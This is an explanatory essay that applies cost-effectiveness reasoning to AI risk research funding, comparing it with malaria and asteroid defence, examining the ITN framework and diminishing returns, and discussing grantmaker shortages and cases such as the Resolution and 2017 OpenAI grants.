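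Countries have also set a target of $5 billion a year for tuberculosis research, and TB Alliance's *Funding for TB and Neglected Disease Research Must Increase* (2025) notes that the 2023 total was only $806 million. TB Alliance develops tuberculosis drugs, so it has an interest in the target, but the target does show how much somebody thinks is enough. Policy Cures Research, which compiles G-FINDER, is more cautious. Its *Neglected Disease Research and Development* (2024) says there is still no good measure of "enough" and recommends looking at the health benefits of new products rather than at other budgets. It gives an early estimate of more than $100 in benefits for every dollar, which had risen to more than $400 by May of the same year. Both estimates are averages, so neither shows the benefit of an additional dollar.

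### Dollars per expected death

Applying this method to AI requires an expected number of deaths. If *p* is the chance that AI causes human extinction in a given year and *N* is the world's population, the expected number is *pN*, and a budget of *S* comes to *S*/(*pN*) per expected death. If *N* is 8.2 billion and *S* is the $566 million that grantmakers gave in 2025, the result depends only on *p*.

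| Assumed chance of extinction each year | Expected deaths each year | Grants per expected death |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.2 million | $69 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 82,000 | $6,900 |
| 1 in 10 million | 820 | $690,000 |

AI risk research gets less money per expected death than malaria research if *p*, the yearly chance of catastrophe, is above about 1 in 17,000, and more if *p* is below that. Epidemiologists can check malaria estimates against surveys and hospital records, and they argue over errors of about a fifth. Informed people disagree about *p* by factors of a thousand or more, and there is no record of past catastrophes to settle the question. The calculation is still useful because it shows that anyone who calls AI risk overfunded relative to malaria on these grounds must believe *p* is below 1 in 17,000, or have some other reason to think the money does little good.

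Spending per expected death can sometimes be estimated without a record of past deaths, as it can for asteroids. No asteroid is known to have killed large numbers of people in recorded history, but astronomers can count asteroids and geologists can date craters. Using such evidence, the US National Research Council estimated in 2010 that impacts would kill about 91 people a year on average over the very long run. NASA's planetary defense spending in fiscal 2024 came to about $3.3 million per expected death, more than 2,500 times the figure for malaria research. Spending on AI risk would match the asteroid figure if the yearly chance of extinction from AI were as low as about 1 in 48 million.

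Someone who thinks the yearly chance is one in a million could therefore correctly call AI risk research generously funded compared with malaria and poorly funded compared with asteroids. The comparisons disagree because the two benchmarks imply such different prices for preventing a death that they cannot both be right.

Comparing yearly spending with yearly risk can also mislead when the risk changes over time. Malaria kills a similar number of people each year, and the long-run risk from asteroids hardly changes, but the danger from AI may be concentrated in the period when companies first build systems that they cannot control. A 5% chance of extinction spread over a century is about 1 in 2,000 a year, while the same chance spread over a decade is about 1 in 200 a year. This year's spending looks ten times smaller relative to the risk in the second case, even though the total risk is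 the same. A donor would do better to compare the total risk with everything that people will spend on it before the danger arrives, which requires forecasting both future budgets and AI progress.

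## Neglectedness and diminishing returns

Dividing a budget by expected deaths shows how much people spend relative to a danger, but not how much good another dollar would do. The ITN framework is a way to estimate that from a cause's importance, tractability and neglectedness. By this method, AI risk research looked exceptionally cost-effective in 2016. Funding has grown so much since then that, with the other inputs unchanged, the next dollar now looks about 80 times less valuable.

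### From a checklist to a formula

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell, developed the framework around 2013, according to EA Forum's *ITN framework*. He was working on GiveWell Labs, which later became Coefficient Giving. GiveWell Labs had decided to choose whole causes rather than individual charities, partly because its staff found they could not judge a project without knowing who else funded work in the same area. GiveWell (2013) planned to ask what each problem was, what people could do about it and who else was working on it. It wanted causes that received unusually little philanthropic funding for their importance and tractability.

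A year later, in *Narrowing down U.S. Policy Areas*, Karnofsky named his criteria importance, tractability and crowdedness. He thought his team could sort policy areas into roughly three levels of importance, and had limited confidence even in that. He also saw that the criteria overlapped, because gaps in existing work are one reason to expect a newcomer to make progress. Instead of multiplying or adding the criteria, he therefore looked for causes that stood out on one and did well on the other two compared with causes that stood out in the same way.

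The formula came from Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute. His 2014 paper *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* estimates the value of research when nobody knows how hard the problem is. In his simplest model, the value of an extra dollar is the benefit of having the solution a year earlier, times a term for the chance of success, divided by the total spent so far. Cotton-Barratt noticed that these three parts matched scale, tractability and neglectedness. He had not set out to reproduce the framework, so he took the match as some evidence for it. But the division by past spending follows from his assumption about difficulty, so the evidence is only as good as that assumption.

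80,000 Hours later adopted a version of the formula. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* calls the factors scale, solvability and neglectedness, and defines each as a ratio:

- Importance = good done ÷ % of the problem solved
- Tractability = % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources
- Neglectedness = % increase in resources ÷ extra dollar

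Multiplying the three ratios cancels "% of the problem solved" and "% increase in resources", leaving good done per extra dollar. For example, suppose solving 1% of a problem is worth $50 million, a 1% increase in spending solves 0.02% of it, and the field spends $10 million a year. An extra dollar raises spending by 0.00001%, so it does $50,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.00001 = $10 worth of good. If the field spent $100 million a year and the other two ratios were the same, the extra dollar would do $1 worth of good.

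### How 80,000 Hours scored AI risk

80,000 Hours estimates that the world spends about $300 billion a year on global health and less than $100 million on ending factory farming. Raw numbers are awkward to compare when causes differ this much, so the organization scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, where two extra points mean ten times as much. Adding the scores is then equivalent to multiplying the ratios.

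| Score | Scale: cut in extinction risk if the problem were solved | Neglectedness: yearly spending | Solvability: share solved by doubling the effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10% | | |
| 14 | 1% | | |
| 12 | 0.1% | $100,000 or less | |
| 10 | 0.01% | $1 million | |
| 8 | 0.001% | $10 million | 100% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | $100 million | 10% |
| 4 | 0.00001% | $1 billion | 1% |
| 2 | 0.000001% | $10 billion | 0.1% |
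| 0 | 0.0000001% | $100 billion | 0.01% |

Solvability was originally a qualitative rating, which 80,000 Hours later replaced with the share of the problem that a doubling of resources would solve.

In *Positively shaping the development of artificial intelligence*, a 2017 profile for 80,000 Hours, Wiblin gave AI risk 15 points for scale, 8 for neglectedness and 4 for solvability. The scale score reflected an estimated 1% to 10% chance of a serious catastrophe within a century. Wiblin put yearly funding at $10 million and guessed that doubling the effort would remove about 1% of the risk.

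The total of 27 points converts back to a probability. On the scale, 15 points is a risk of about 3.2%, halfway between 1% and 10% in logarithmic terms. Removing 1% of that risk lowers the chance of catastrophe by about 0.03 percentage points. The doubling would take $10 million a year or, on 80,000 Hours' scale, about 100 full-time staff. Each additional person would therefore lower the chance of catastrophe by about 3 in a million.

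According to Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*, 80,000 Hours' 2016 scores ranked AI risk first of ten causes and health in developing countries last, with AI risk more than a thousand times as promising. 80,000 Hours does not believe that causes differ as much as its scores imply. It is reasonably confident that one problem is better to work on than another only when their totals differ by at least four points, a factor of 100, and it considers a difference of three points or less a close call.

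### Why the value of the next dollar falls

Neglectedness matters because of diminishing returns, and the formula works best when those returns are logarithmic. Let *R* be a field's yearly spending, and suppose its benefit is *k* ln(*R*) plus a constant, where *k* combines the problem's importance and tractability. The value of the next dollar is the slope of that curve, *k*/*R*, and each doubling of spending adds the same benefit, *k* ln(2). Going from $5 million to $10 million therefore does as much good as going from $500 million to $1 billion, at a hundredth of the cost.

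Under logarithmic returns, the tractability ratio is the same at every level of spending, so past funding affects only the neglectedness ratio. With other curves, tractability changes as spending grows. If every dollar did the same amount of good, a 1% increase in a field's budget would achieve more as the field grew, because 1% would be more money. Tractability would rise exactly as fast as neglectedness fell, so a donor would have no reason to prefer a neglected field. The three ratios always multiply to the right answer, but whether it is good advice to look for neglected causes depends on the shape of the curve.

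One argument for logarithmic returns assumes that we don't know how much spending a problem will take to solve. Cotton-Barratt considers a problem that researchers solve completely once spending reaches some threshold, and not at all before then. If nobody knows the threshold even to within a factor of ten, it is roughly as likely to lie between $10 million and $100 million as between $100 million and $1 billion. Suppose it lies between $10 million and $100 billion. That range contains four tenfold steps, each with a 25% chance of including the threshold. Raising total spending from $10 million to $100 million then buys a 25% chance of success for $90 million, and the next 25% costs $900 million. In general, if the threshold is between *x* and *y*, the chance of success once spending reaches *z* is ln(*z*/*x*)/ln(*y*/*x*), and the next dollar adds 1/(*z* ln(*y*/*x*)).

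This argument fails when people know something about the difficulty. If the work includes a long and predictable task, for instance, success cannot come before someone finishes it. The argument also concerns total spending to date, whereas 80,000 Hours counts yearly spending. The difference does not matter for a field that grows at a steady rate, because its total to date is always the same multiple of its yearly budget.

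On this approach, a field that already gets billions can still look underfunded if its spending is small compared with the expected benefit. In a rough calculation for nuclear fusion, Cotton-Barratt assumed yearly spending of $5 billion, a benefit of $1 trillion a year from a solution, and a 50% chance of success by the time total spending had grown a hundredfold. These assumptions gave an expected benefit of $22 per dollar.

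A related argument applies to fields with many separate problems. Imagine ten problems that cost $1 million each to solve, ten that cost $10 million and ten that cost $100 million, all equally valuable. Researchers who start with the cheapest solve ten for the first $10 million, ten more for the next $100 million and the last ten for another $1 billion. Returns can diminish in a similar way even if researchers don't know in advance which problems are easy. Cotton-Barratt modelled 100 problems, each 5% harder than the one before, with researchers working on all of them at once. When spending rose from 200 units to 1,000, the return on the next unit fell to about a quarter of its earlier level, compared with a fifth under logarithmic returns.

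Some historical evidence also points to logarithmic returns. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued in 1978 that science had produced first-rate discoveries at a steady rate while its resources grew exponentially, as we would expect if returns were logarithmic. Cotton-Barratt adds that the number of new drugs approved in the United States each year has also stayed roughly level despite exponentially rising resources, though he notes that this may have other causes. Young fields, which certainly included AI risk research in 2016, seem to behave differently. Roland Wagner-Döbler found that the number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of all contributors in mature fields, but with the square root in new ones. If progress follows the square root of spending, the value of the next dollar falls much more slowly as a field grows.

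### From $6.56 million to $540 million

Farquhar counted $6.56 million of spending on AI risk research in 2016. Grantmakers gave $566 million in 2025, or roughly $540 million after deducting about 5% for grants that two funders may both have counted. That is 82 times the 2016 figure. If *k* has not changed, the value of the next dollar has fallen by the same factor, from *k*/6.56 million to *k*/540 million.

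If each doubling of funding removes 1% of the risk, as Wiblin guesses, removing 1% would have cost an extra $6.56 million a year in 2016 and would cost an extra $540 million a year now. An extra $100,000 would have removed about 0.022% of the risk in 2016, but only 0.00027% in 2025. AI risk therefore loses 3.8 points on 80,000 Hours' scale, which is almost the gap at which 80,000 Hours becomes reasonably confident that one problem is better to work on than another. The 82-fold increase in funding is just over six doublings, so it would itself have removed only about 6% of the risk.

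For the next dollar to be worth as much as in 2016, the estimated risk multiplied by the tractability would have to be 82 times higher. The table shows some combinations that would achieve this.

| Estimated risk of catastrophe | Share of the risk that a doubling must remove |
|---|---|
| 3.2%, as in the 2017 score | 82% |
| 10% | 26% |
| 30% | 9% |
| 80% | 3% |

A higher estimate of the risk could not make up the whole difference, because 82 times 3.2% is more than 100%. 80,000 Hours raised its estimate to around 10% over the next century in its 2022 profile, *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*. On that estimate, tractability would have to be 26 times higher to make up the rest. Tractability may well have risen, because researchers can now experiment on capable models, whereas in 2016 they had to guess what such systems would be like. But a 26-fold increase would mean that doubling the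 field once more would remove a quarter of the danger, which few people who work on the problem would promise.

Years of work without a solution also change the estimate of tractability, but only slightly. Suppose that in 2016 researchers had an even chance of solving an all-or-nothing problem before total spending grew a thousandfold. In Cotton-Barratt's model, the chance of success per doubling of total spending was then 5%. If spending grew 82-fold without a solution, the chance for the next doubling would be about 7%. The lack of a solution is evidence that the problem isn't easy, which lowers the estimate, but it also rules out the spending levels already passed as the point of success, which raises the estimate by slightly more.

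AI risk could keep its rank among causes without making up the whole 82-fold fall. If nothing about health in developing countries had changed, a thousandfold lead over it would shrink to about twelvefold, which 80,000 Hours would consider a close call. Funding for other causes has also grown. Foundations' giving to climate work rose nearly sevenfold between 2015 and 2024, so AI risk has lost less ground to climate change than the factor of 82 suggests.

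The factor of 82 is uncertain, because only the 2016 total includes company safety teams and only the 2025 total includes much besides research. If only half of the grants paid for research, spending grew 41-fold. Counting all the grants and adding $190 million, the low estimate for Anthropic's safety research, gives 111-fold growth. The number of people working on the problem has grown less. Wiblin estimated in 2017 that it was under 100, and 80,000 Hours now estimates a few thousand, so the workforce has grown at least 30-fold if the current number is 3,000. Spending has grown faster partly because each researcher costs more than in 2016.

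The assumed curve of diminishing returns matters more than any of these choices. If returns grow with the square root of spending, an 82-fold increase in spending lowers the value of the next dollar only ninefold.

All these calculations treat each year's spending separately. If the total research completed before dangerous systems arrive is what matters, a dollar spent in 2016 and a dollar spent in 2025 could be worth the same. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) gives reasons to prefer the earlier dollar. The danger might arrive before the later money does, and more people will probably work on the problem in future. But a donor in 2016 who foresaw the growth in funding should have considered the field less neglected than it looked from that year's budget, at least for research that could wait.

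### Objections to the framework

Critics argue that neglectedness is already part of tractability. A field may be easy to make progress in because few people have worked on it, so scoring it highly on both criteria counts the same fact twice. 80,000 Hours admits that the informal version of its framework has this problem. The formal version avoids it by measuring tractability as what doubling the field's resources would achieve, whatever the field's current size.

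Another complaint is that the formal version adds nothing, which is true algebraically. Anyone who knows all three ratios already knows the good done per dollar, and because the middle quantities cancel, any others could take their place. The ratios are useful only if people can estimate them more reliably than the final answer. For AI risk they probably can, up to a point. Published grants give a rough figure for spending, and an expert can at least discuss what a field twice the size would do, while hardly anyone has a useful intuition about how much $1,000 changes the chance of extinction.

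A small field can also have increasing returns because of fixed costs. If a laboratory needs $8 million of computers and has raised $7 million, a donor with $1 million would do more good by completing the purchase than by starting work in an empty field. 80,000 Hours thinks increasing returns are more common within organisations than across whole problem areas. It also points out that early work on an untouched problem shows whether the problem is worth pursuing.

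A further reply comes from Cotton-Barratt's model, in which problems yield nothing until they are solved, but the expected return still diminishes because nobody knows where the threshold is. This reply doesn't help when the threshold is known, as with the price of a computer. A donor who can pay the whole $8 million can avoid the difficulty by judging the average return on that sum instead of the return on its first dollar.

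A field may also be neglected because informed people looked at it and judged it hopeless. 80,000 Hours accepts that neglect is a good sign only when others have bad reasons for staying away. Its example is ageing, which it says causes almost two thirds of the world's ill health. Very few institutes study how to prevent the physical causes of ageing, partly because many scientists think this is extremely hard.

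In 2016, AI risk was neglected for reasons of both kinds. Governments could leave the cost to one another, and most of the people who might benefit had not been born, but neither reason affects whether the research would work. However, some computer scientists had considered the problem and thought it was too early to study, since the methods behind advanced AI might turn out to be completely different. A donor who disagreed with them needed an argument other than the low budget for why they were wrong.

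Conversely, if funding grew because informed people came to think the research more promising, then *k* has risen and the factor of 82 overstates the fall. But the growth is weak evidence of this, because one organisation, funded mainly by one pair of donors, supplied 72% of the grants in 2025.

Multiplying the three factors also multiplies their errors. Suppose each estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of 10 in either direction. The product could then easily be wrong by a factor of about 50 if the errors are independent, and by 1,000 if all three err in the same direction. The top-ranked cause is also more likely than the others to have benefited from errors, so its true value is probably lower than its score. 80,000 Hours says that an unusually high score may simply be a mistake, but defends the exercise on the grounds that the differences between causes are often larger than the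 errors. Scores with a fiftyfold error can be used to detect a thousandfold difference between causes, but not to rank causes that differ by a factor of twelve.

A problem's score also depends on how broadly it is defined. Malaria looks more pressing than global health as a whole because it is an especially promising part of it, and anyone who wants a high score can keep narrowing the definition. At the extreme, helping one particular poor person whom no charity has reached would count as a completely neglected cause, although it would do no more good than helping the person next door. A broad definition can mislead in the other direction by hiding neglected work. *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* makes this point, and it applies to AI risk research, which gets $540 million a year but may still contain a useful line of work that gets nothing.

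Finally, the formula breaks down when current spending is close to zero. As *R* approaches zero, *k*/*R* grows without limit, and a percentage increase from zero is undefined. If the formula were taken literally, the first dollar spent on any unstudied problem would be worth more than a dollar spent anywhere else. 80,000 Hours therefore assumes that at least $1 million already goes to any problem, unless a thorough search shows otherwise.

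A more general fix is to add a constant to *R* for work that helps unintentionally. If mainstream computer science contributed the equivalent of $10 million a year to AI risk research in both 2016 and 2025, the effective total rose from $16.6 million to $550 million, and the value of the next dollar fell 33-fold instead of 82-fold. The $10 million is invented, and nobody has measured the real figure, but the example shows that indirect work can change the result a lot when a field is small.

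### Proposed repairs

The word "neglected" can imply that people have wrongly ignored a cause, so the smallest fix is to say "crowdedness" instead of "neglectedness", as Karnofsky did in 2014. 80,000 Hours mixes the two ideas in its own table, where the "Crowdedness Score" column gives more points to less crowded problems.

Some who prefer the newer word also change the formula. They define tractability as the share of the problem that one more dollar solves, and plot it against the field's total spending. Crowdedness is then the field's current position on that curve. This removes the double counting and works for any kind of returns, but it requires estimating a whole curve, while 80,000 Hours' version needs only one number for solvability.

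In *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework*, MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder (2022) replace neglectedness with "leverage", a measure of how existing work affects the value of more work. They define tractability as the average progress per dollar over the whole problem, and leverage as the progress from the next dollar divided by that average. Suppose that solving a problem completely would cost $10 billion, so that $100 million solves 1% of it on average. If the next $100 million would solve 2%, leverage is 2. If every dollar achieves the same amount, leverage is 1 however much the field has spent. If fixed costs hold back early progress, leverage starts below 1 and rises.

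Leverage therefore handles the cases where the original formula misleads. For AI risk, it is also harder to estimate than neglectedness. A funder can look up the field's budget, but would have to know roughly what a full solution costs to calculate average progress. If that cost could be anything from $1 billion to $1 trillion, the estimate of average progress ranges over a factor of 1,000.

The most radical proposal is to skip the factors and estimate directly what a particular grant would do. 80,000 Hours calls this sensible where data exist. Health economists, for example, can compare treatments by their cost per year of healthy life, without knowing each disease's total budget or assuming that returns diminish. Direct estimates also apply to projects, which are what donors fund.

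For AI risk, such an estimate might start with a $10 million project that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a method that cuts the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 9%. On average, the project lowers the risk by 1 in 100,000. The calculation doesn't include the field's total spending, but that spending still matters indirectly, because in a crowded field another funder is more likely to have paid for the project anyway. The weak point is the 1 in 1,000 figure. According to 80,000 Hours, direct estimates are extremely hard for original research, political advocacy and fields with no well-studied interventions, and AI risk research has features of all three.

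A funder can use the three factors to decide which causes to investigate, then use direct estimates to choose grants. In 2016 there were few AI safety projects to examine, and the field's tiny budget was one of the few facts a donor could check. Funders now have about a decade of grants and results to study, so the budget alone is a much weaker argument for giving more.

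## Tractability: whether more research money lowers the risk

To judge whether AI risk research deserves more money, a donor needs to know how much each extra dollar lowers the probability of catastrophe. Estimating this with the ITN formula requires a figure for tractability, which for AI risk is a guess.

No experiment can measure the effect of extra research money on existential risk, because there is only one world to observe and an existential catastrophe can happen in it at most once. Suppose an extra $1 billion would lower the risk from 10% to 9.9%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a usual standard in medical trials, researchers would need about 1.4 million worlds that got the money and as many that did not. A funder could choose at random among borderline applicants and later compare the work of those who got grants with the work of those who did not. That would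 show whether grants lead to more research, but someone would still have to judge how much the research lowers the risk from AI systems that nobody has built yet.

### A calculation from three guesses

In 2015 Owen Cotton-Barratt and a colleague put an online calculator on the website of the Global Priorities Project, a research group connected with effective altruism. As they explain in *How much does work in AI safety help the world*, they wanted the chance that one more safety researcher would avert an existential catastrophe. They thought people could estimate it better by answering three easier questions:

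- How large is the total existential risk from highly capable AI, allowing for all the safety work that people will do?
- How many people will be working on safety by the time such systems arrive?
- What share of the bad outcomes would a community twice that size avert?

If the answers are *r*, *n* and *d*, doubling the community adds *n* people and lowers the risk by *rd*, so each extra person lowers it by *rd*/*n* on average. With invented answers of 10%, 10,000 people and 5%, each extra person lowers the risk by 0.1 × 0.05 ÷ 10,000, or 1 in 2 million. If a researcher costs $300,000 a year, as Farquhar assumed for company staff, and works for ten years, that reduction costs $3 million. The table shows the results for other guesses.

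| Guesses | Chance that one more researcher averts catastrophe | Fall in risk from $1 billion | Cost per expected life saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1 in 2 million | 0.017 percentage points | $730 |
| Community of 1,000 instead of 10,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 0.17 points | $73 |
| Any one guess ten times less favourable | 1 in 20 million | 0.0017 points | $7,300 |
| All three ten times less favourable | 1 in 2 billion | 0.000017 points | $730,000 |

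The last column counts only the 8.2 billion people alive now. GiveWell's top charities save a life for roughly $3,000 to $5,500, so a tenfold change in one guess can change whether AI risk research looks more cost-effective than malaria nets. Cotton-Barratt and his colleague expected their method to be accurate only to "within a few orders of magnitude".

They also proposed a benchmark of 1 in 10 billion for a person's chance of averting catastrophe. Fewer than 10 billion people share whatever influence humanity now has over its future, so someone whose chance is much worse than that could probably use their share better elsewhere. But this benchmark is too lenient to guide a donor, because even the chance in the bottom row of the table, at $730,000 per life, is five times the benchmark.

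One reader complained that he was now confused about two of the new questions instead of the original one. Another thought that people who join early achieve more than the community's eventual size suggests, because some research must be done in sequence and a large workforce later cannot make up for a slow start. The reply was that this would probably change the answer by less than a factor of ten, which could still be enough to reverse the comparison with GiveWell.

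### Where the guesses come from

Later calculations give very different answers, mostly because they use different inputs. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* measures impact in "microdooms", each a one-in-a-million reduction in existential risk. Its main model has logarithmic returns and a workforce of 350. It assumes that an ideal workforce of 100,000 would lower the risk by 20 percentage points. One more career then averts 0.2 ÷ (350 × ln 100,000), or about 49 microdooms, nearly a hundred times the 0.5 microdooms in the first row of the table.

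Most of that gap comes from using the current workforce instead of its eventual size. With 3,000 people, roughly today's number, the same model gives about 6 microdooms. The model also implies that the first 350 researchers achieved half of the possible reduction, or 10 percentage points, and nobody has evidence of such a large success. A linear version, in which growth from 350 people to 10,000 removes 10 points of risk, gives 10 microdooms per career. In another version, a tenth of the researchers account for 90% of the impact, so the average researcher averts 286 microdooms and the median one only 31. But these two figures are shares of an assumed past success, not estimates of what a newcomer would add.

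In a 2022 forecasting tournament, people with strong forecasting records put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, while specialists put it at 3%. Tractability has had much less attention. In *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?*, Hazem (2026) assumed that each doubling of research removes 5% of the risk, based on a forum comment suggesting 5% to 10%. Hazem admits that nobody has measured the figure. Wiblin's earlier guess was 1%. These guesses differ by a factor of ten, though they all come from people who take the problem seriously.

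Hazem also mistakenly listed a forecasting group's estimate of the risk of AI catastrophe as 0.75% in the calculator, when the group's published figure was 25%. Because the estimated impact is proportional to the risk, this error alone made a safety career look 33 times less valuable than the group's forecast implied. Hazem now recommends that users enter their own numbers.

Some data from other fields shows how much output varies between researchers. At Norwegian universities in the 1980s, the less productive half of researchers produced about 15% of the output, or 0.3 times the average per person. Hazem applied that ratio to a new graduate's first two years and higher ratios to later years, so that 3.6 years of work counted as 1.7 years by an average researcher. By this estimate, a budget spent mainly on newcomers would buy about half as much research as the same number of average researchers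 would produce. The analogy is loose, since the Norwegian data covers established academics and counts publications, and even a large number of publications might not make AI safer.

The history of science and drug development is some evidence for logarithmic returns, but it can't show how much each doubling of AI risk research would achieve. A commenter on Taylor's *Expected impact of a career in AI safety under different opinions* (2022) also questions whether returns are logarithmic. One brilliant researcher might have almost no chance of solving the problem alone, while an organisation with a hundred times as much talent might succeed. A hundredfold increase is fewer than seven doublings, so if each doubling removed 5% of the risk, the increase would remove less than a third of it.

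### Researchers and the people who fund them

All these calculations assume that money can buy more research, but a field can grow slowly even when it has willing donors and applicants. Marius Hobbhahn, who had recently started a safety organisation himself, argued in *There should be more AI safety orgs* (2023) that talented people were going unused because existing groups could not expand fast enough to employ them. According to figures that Hazem cites, applications to MATS, a large training programme for safety researchers, were more recently growing 1.8-fold a year, while the number of trained people working in the field grew only 1.25-fold. If both rates held for three years, there would be three times as many applicants for each working researcher as at the start. Extra money helps little if the field lacks experienced people to supervise newcomers.

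Spending more on research also requires people to choose the grants. Julian Hazell, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, estimated in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026) that only 30 to 60 people in the world do this work for AI safety. If grantmakers give the $1.85 billion they expect to give in 2026, each of these people will have to place an average of $31 million to $62 million. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that much of the new money might take years to reach projects. FAR.AI, which passes on some of its funding to other researchers, also has too few evaluators, so it considers only people whom experts nominate (*Grantmaking*).

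In May 2026 Luke Muehlhauser of Coefficient Giving set off a long argument about this with *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*. He wrote that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and that without that hire the money would usually sit in an account for another year. The blogger Scott Alexander doubted this. He could immediately name five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million, and he pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund hires temporary evaluators who investigate for a month or two and then direct millions of dollars.

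Muehlhauser replied that an organisation might want funders other than Coefficient Giving, might be waiting for a review, or might be able to use more money well but not well enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard for returns. The last reason suggests that the field could absorb more money straight away if funders accepted less benefit per dollar. The shortage of grantmakers results partly from how selective funders choose to be.

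Marcus Abramovitch, another participant, estimated that about 1,400 people worked on AI safety and about 50 made grants, or 28 for each grantmaker. He suspected that some grantmakers should do research instead. A Coefficient Giving employee answered that the relevant number was how many people could work in the field if funded. Grantmakers now spend much of their time finding people to start new organisations, which takes far more work per dollar than judging applications.

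Aaron Scher thought the case for more grantmakers depended on whether this search for founders succeeds, and he had seen no evidence to justify confidence that it would. Coefficient Giving staff say it has gone well so far, but they were also advertising jobs. Peter Favaloro, who makes technical grants there, had earlier said that a shortage of grantmakers limited its giving, but he was also surprised by how few excellent technical projects were ready to be funded. If good projects are scarce, more people to read proposals won't help much, but people who can start new projects might. More than 1,500 people applied for the jobs Muehlhauser advertised, but Coefficient Giving was still short of applicants it wanted to hire.

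### What the Resolution grant shows

Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution is the largest single test of whether the field can absorb such sums. It is 24 times what the whole field spent in 2016. Resolution's *Announcing our USD160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on hiring success and computing needs. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation.

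A shortage of evaluators need not hold back very large grants, since approving one $160 million grant takes far less work than approving 160 grants of $1 million. Coefficient Giving has also changed its rules so that a typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. It approved $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's institute 12 days after the first conversation. Most of its grants above $20 million for global catastrophic risks date from 2026. But faster decisions leave less time to notice a bad plan.

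The funder seems to have been unsure whether Resolution could use the money well, since nearly a third of the grant depends on conditions that Resolution might not meet. Resolution plans to pay well above nonprofit and academic salaries, though it will not match the shares that leading AI companies offer. The field grows if Resolution recruits mathematicians who would otherwise have worked on something else. But when it hires from another safety laboratory, the field gains only the difference between what those people do at Resolution and what they would have done in their old jobs.

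Spending on computing power can use up a larger budget without adding researchers. If computing rises from a fifth of a laboratory's costs to half, the same grant pays for only five eighths as many people. METR's computing budget, for example, was growing very rapidly, according to *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in*. But computing can also replace some human work. Resolution plans to spend heavily on AI systems that help with its theoretical research, and says such systems can now make nontrivial progress on theory. If this works, a field with few experienced people could use far more money than one would expect from its headcount. Resolution says it may instead find evidence of why alignment is hard, which would be useful but would not by itself make AI safer.

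### Research that companies would have done anyway

A grant lowers the risk only if it pays for something that would not otherwise have happened in time. If a project would lower the risk by 10 in a million, but there is a 70% chance that a company would have done the same work soon enough, the grant's expected effect is 3 in a million. Hazem likewise counted only 30% of a new researcher's work as additional, and called this a judgement rather than a derivation.

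A grant's value also depends on when the work would have been done without it. If a company would have produced the same method a year later, the grant makes it available one year sooner. That makes a difference only if the dangerous system arrives during that year. If the chance of that is 10%, the grant is worth a tenth of what it would be if nobody else would ever have done the work. It is worth more if other researchers can build on the early result, or if the danger is close.

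Companies have the strongest reason to pay for safety research that also improves their products, such as methods that make a model follow instructions. They have much less reason to pay for work that might show a product should not be released, and they cannot check themselves independently. A donor who wants to pay for work that would not otherwise be funded should therefore favour outside testing, or theory with no near-term commercial use, even if a company could do either more cheaply. Anthropic's large internal safety budget makes another dollar of similar interpretability research less valuable, but it does not replace outside investigation of Anthropic.

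### When safety money does harm

The estimates above assume that research helps at least a little. In a comment on Hazem's calculator, Michael Dickens said its biggest omission was the possibility that research does net harm. He believes that much past safety research made AI easier to sell and so sped up its development. He also worries that work on current models draws people away from problems that will matter more in much more capable systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, argued that even useless safety research does harm, because it takes up attention and can create false hope.

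Hazem suggested a simple way to account for the possibility that more research raises the risk. If there is a 90% chance that doubling the field cuts the risk by 10% and a 10% chance that it raises the risk by 10%, the expected cut is 8%. With chances of 60% and 40%, it is only 2%. Doubt about the direction of the effect can therefore matter as much as doubt about its size. Another commenter pointed to a model by the research group Rethink Priorities, whose default settings give a small alignment project a 96.4% chance of having no effect and, if it does have one, a 70% chance that the effect is good. If good and bad effects were equally large, the bad ones would cancel about 43% of the expected benefit.

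Research can also do harm by taking good people away from better work. *Dan Braun's Shortform* (2026) complains that funding and jobs discourage researchers from choosing ambitious problems. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research replied that attempts to reverse-engineer neural networks were "probably pretty bad for the AI safety field overall", because the people who worked on them could have done something more useful. Redwood Research competes for the same people and money, so he has a stake in the question. But if he is right, the money spent over a decade of growth in one of the field's most popular subjects lowered the risk by less than it could have elsewhere.

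### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

The best-known example of possible harm is Open Philanthropy's March 2017 grant to OpenAI, which provided $30 million for general support, at $10 million a year for three years. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, also joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy expected this partnership to provide most of the benefit, by influencing OpenAI's approach to safety and governance, and the money itself to provide less. It disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister.

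OpenAI's backers had pledged $1 billion, but the nonprofit eventually received only about $130 million in donations. Open Philanthropy supplied nearly a quarter of that, so its grant mattered more than OpenAI's early publicity suggested. The grant was for general support, which left OpenAI free to spend it on capability research or on safety.

Those who think the grant helped can point to OpenAI's early safety team. In 2017 Christiano, Amodei and colleagues showed how to train an AI system from people's judgements of its behaviour, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Christiano later argued that the method had done little to speed up AI and was a necessary step towards better ways of supervising it. Critics think the same research shows that the grant did harm, because OpenAI used the method to turn a language model into ChatGPT, which set off a commercial race. The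 research was well under way when the money arrived, so the grant probably did not cause it, but the grant did help to support the laboratory that turned the research into a product.

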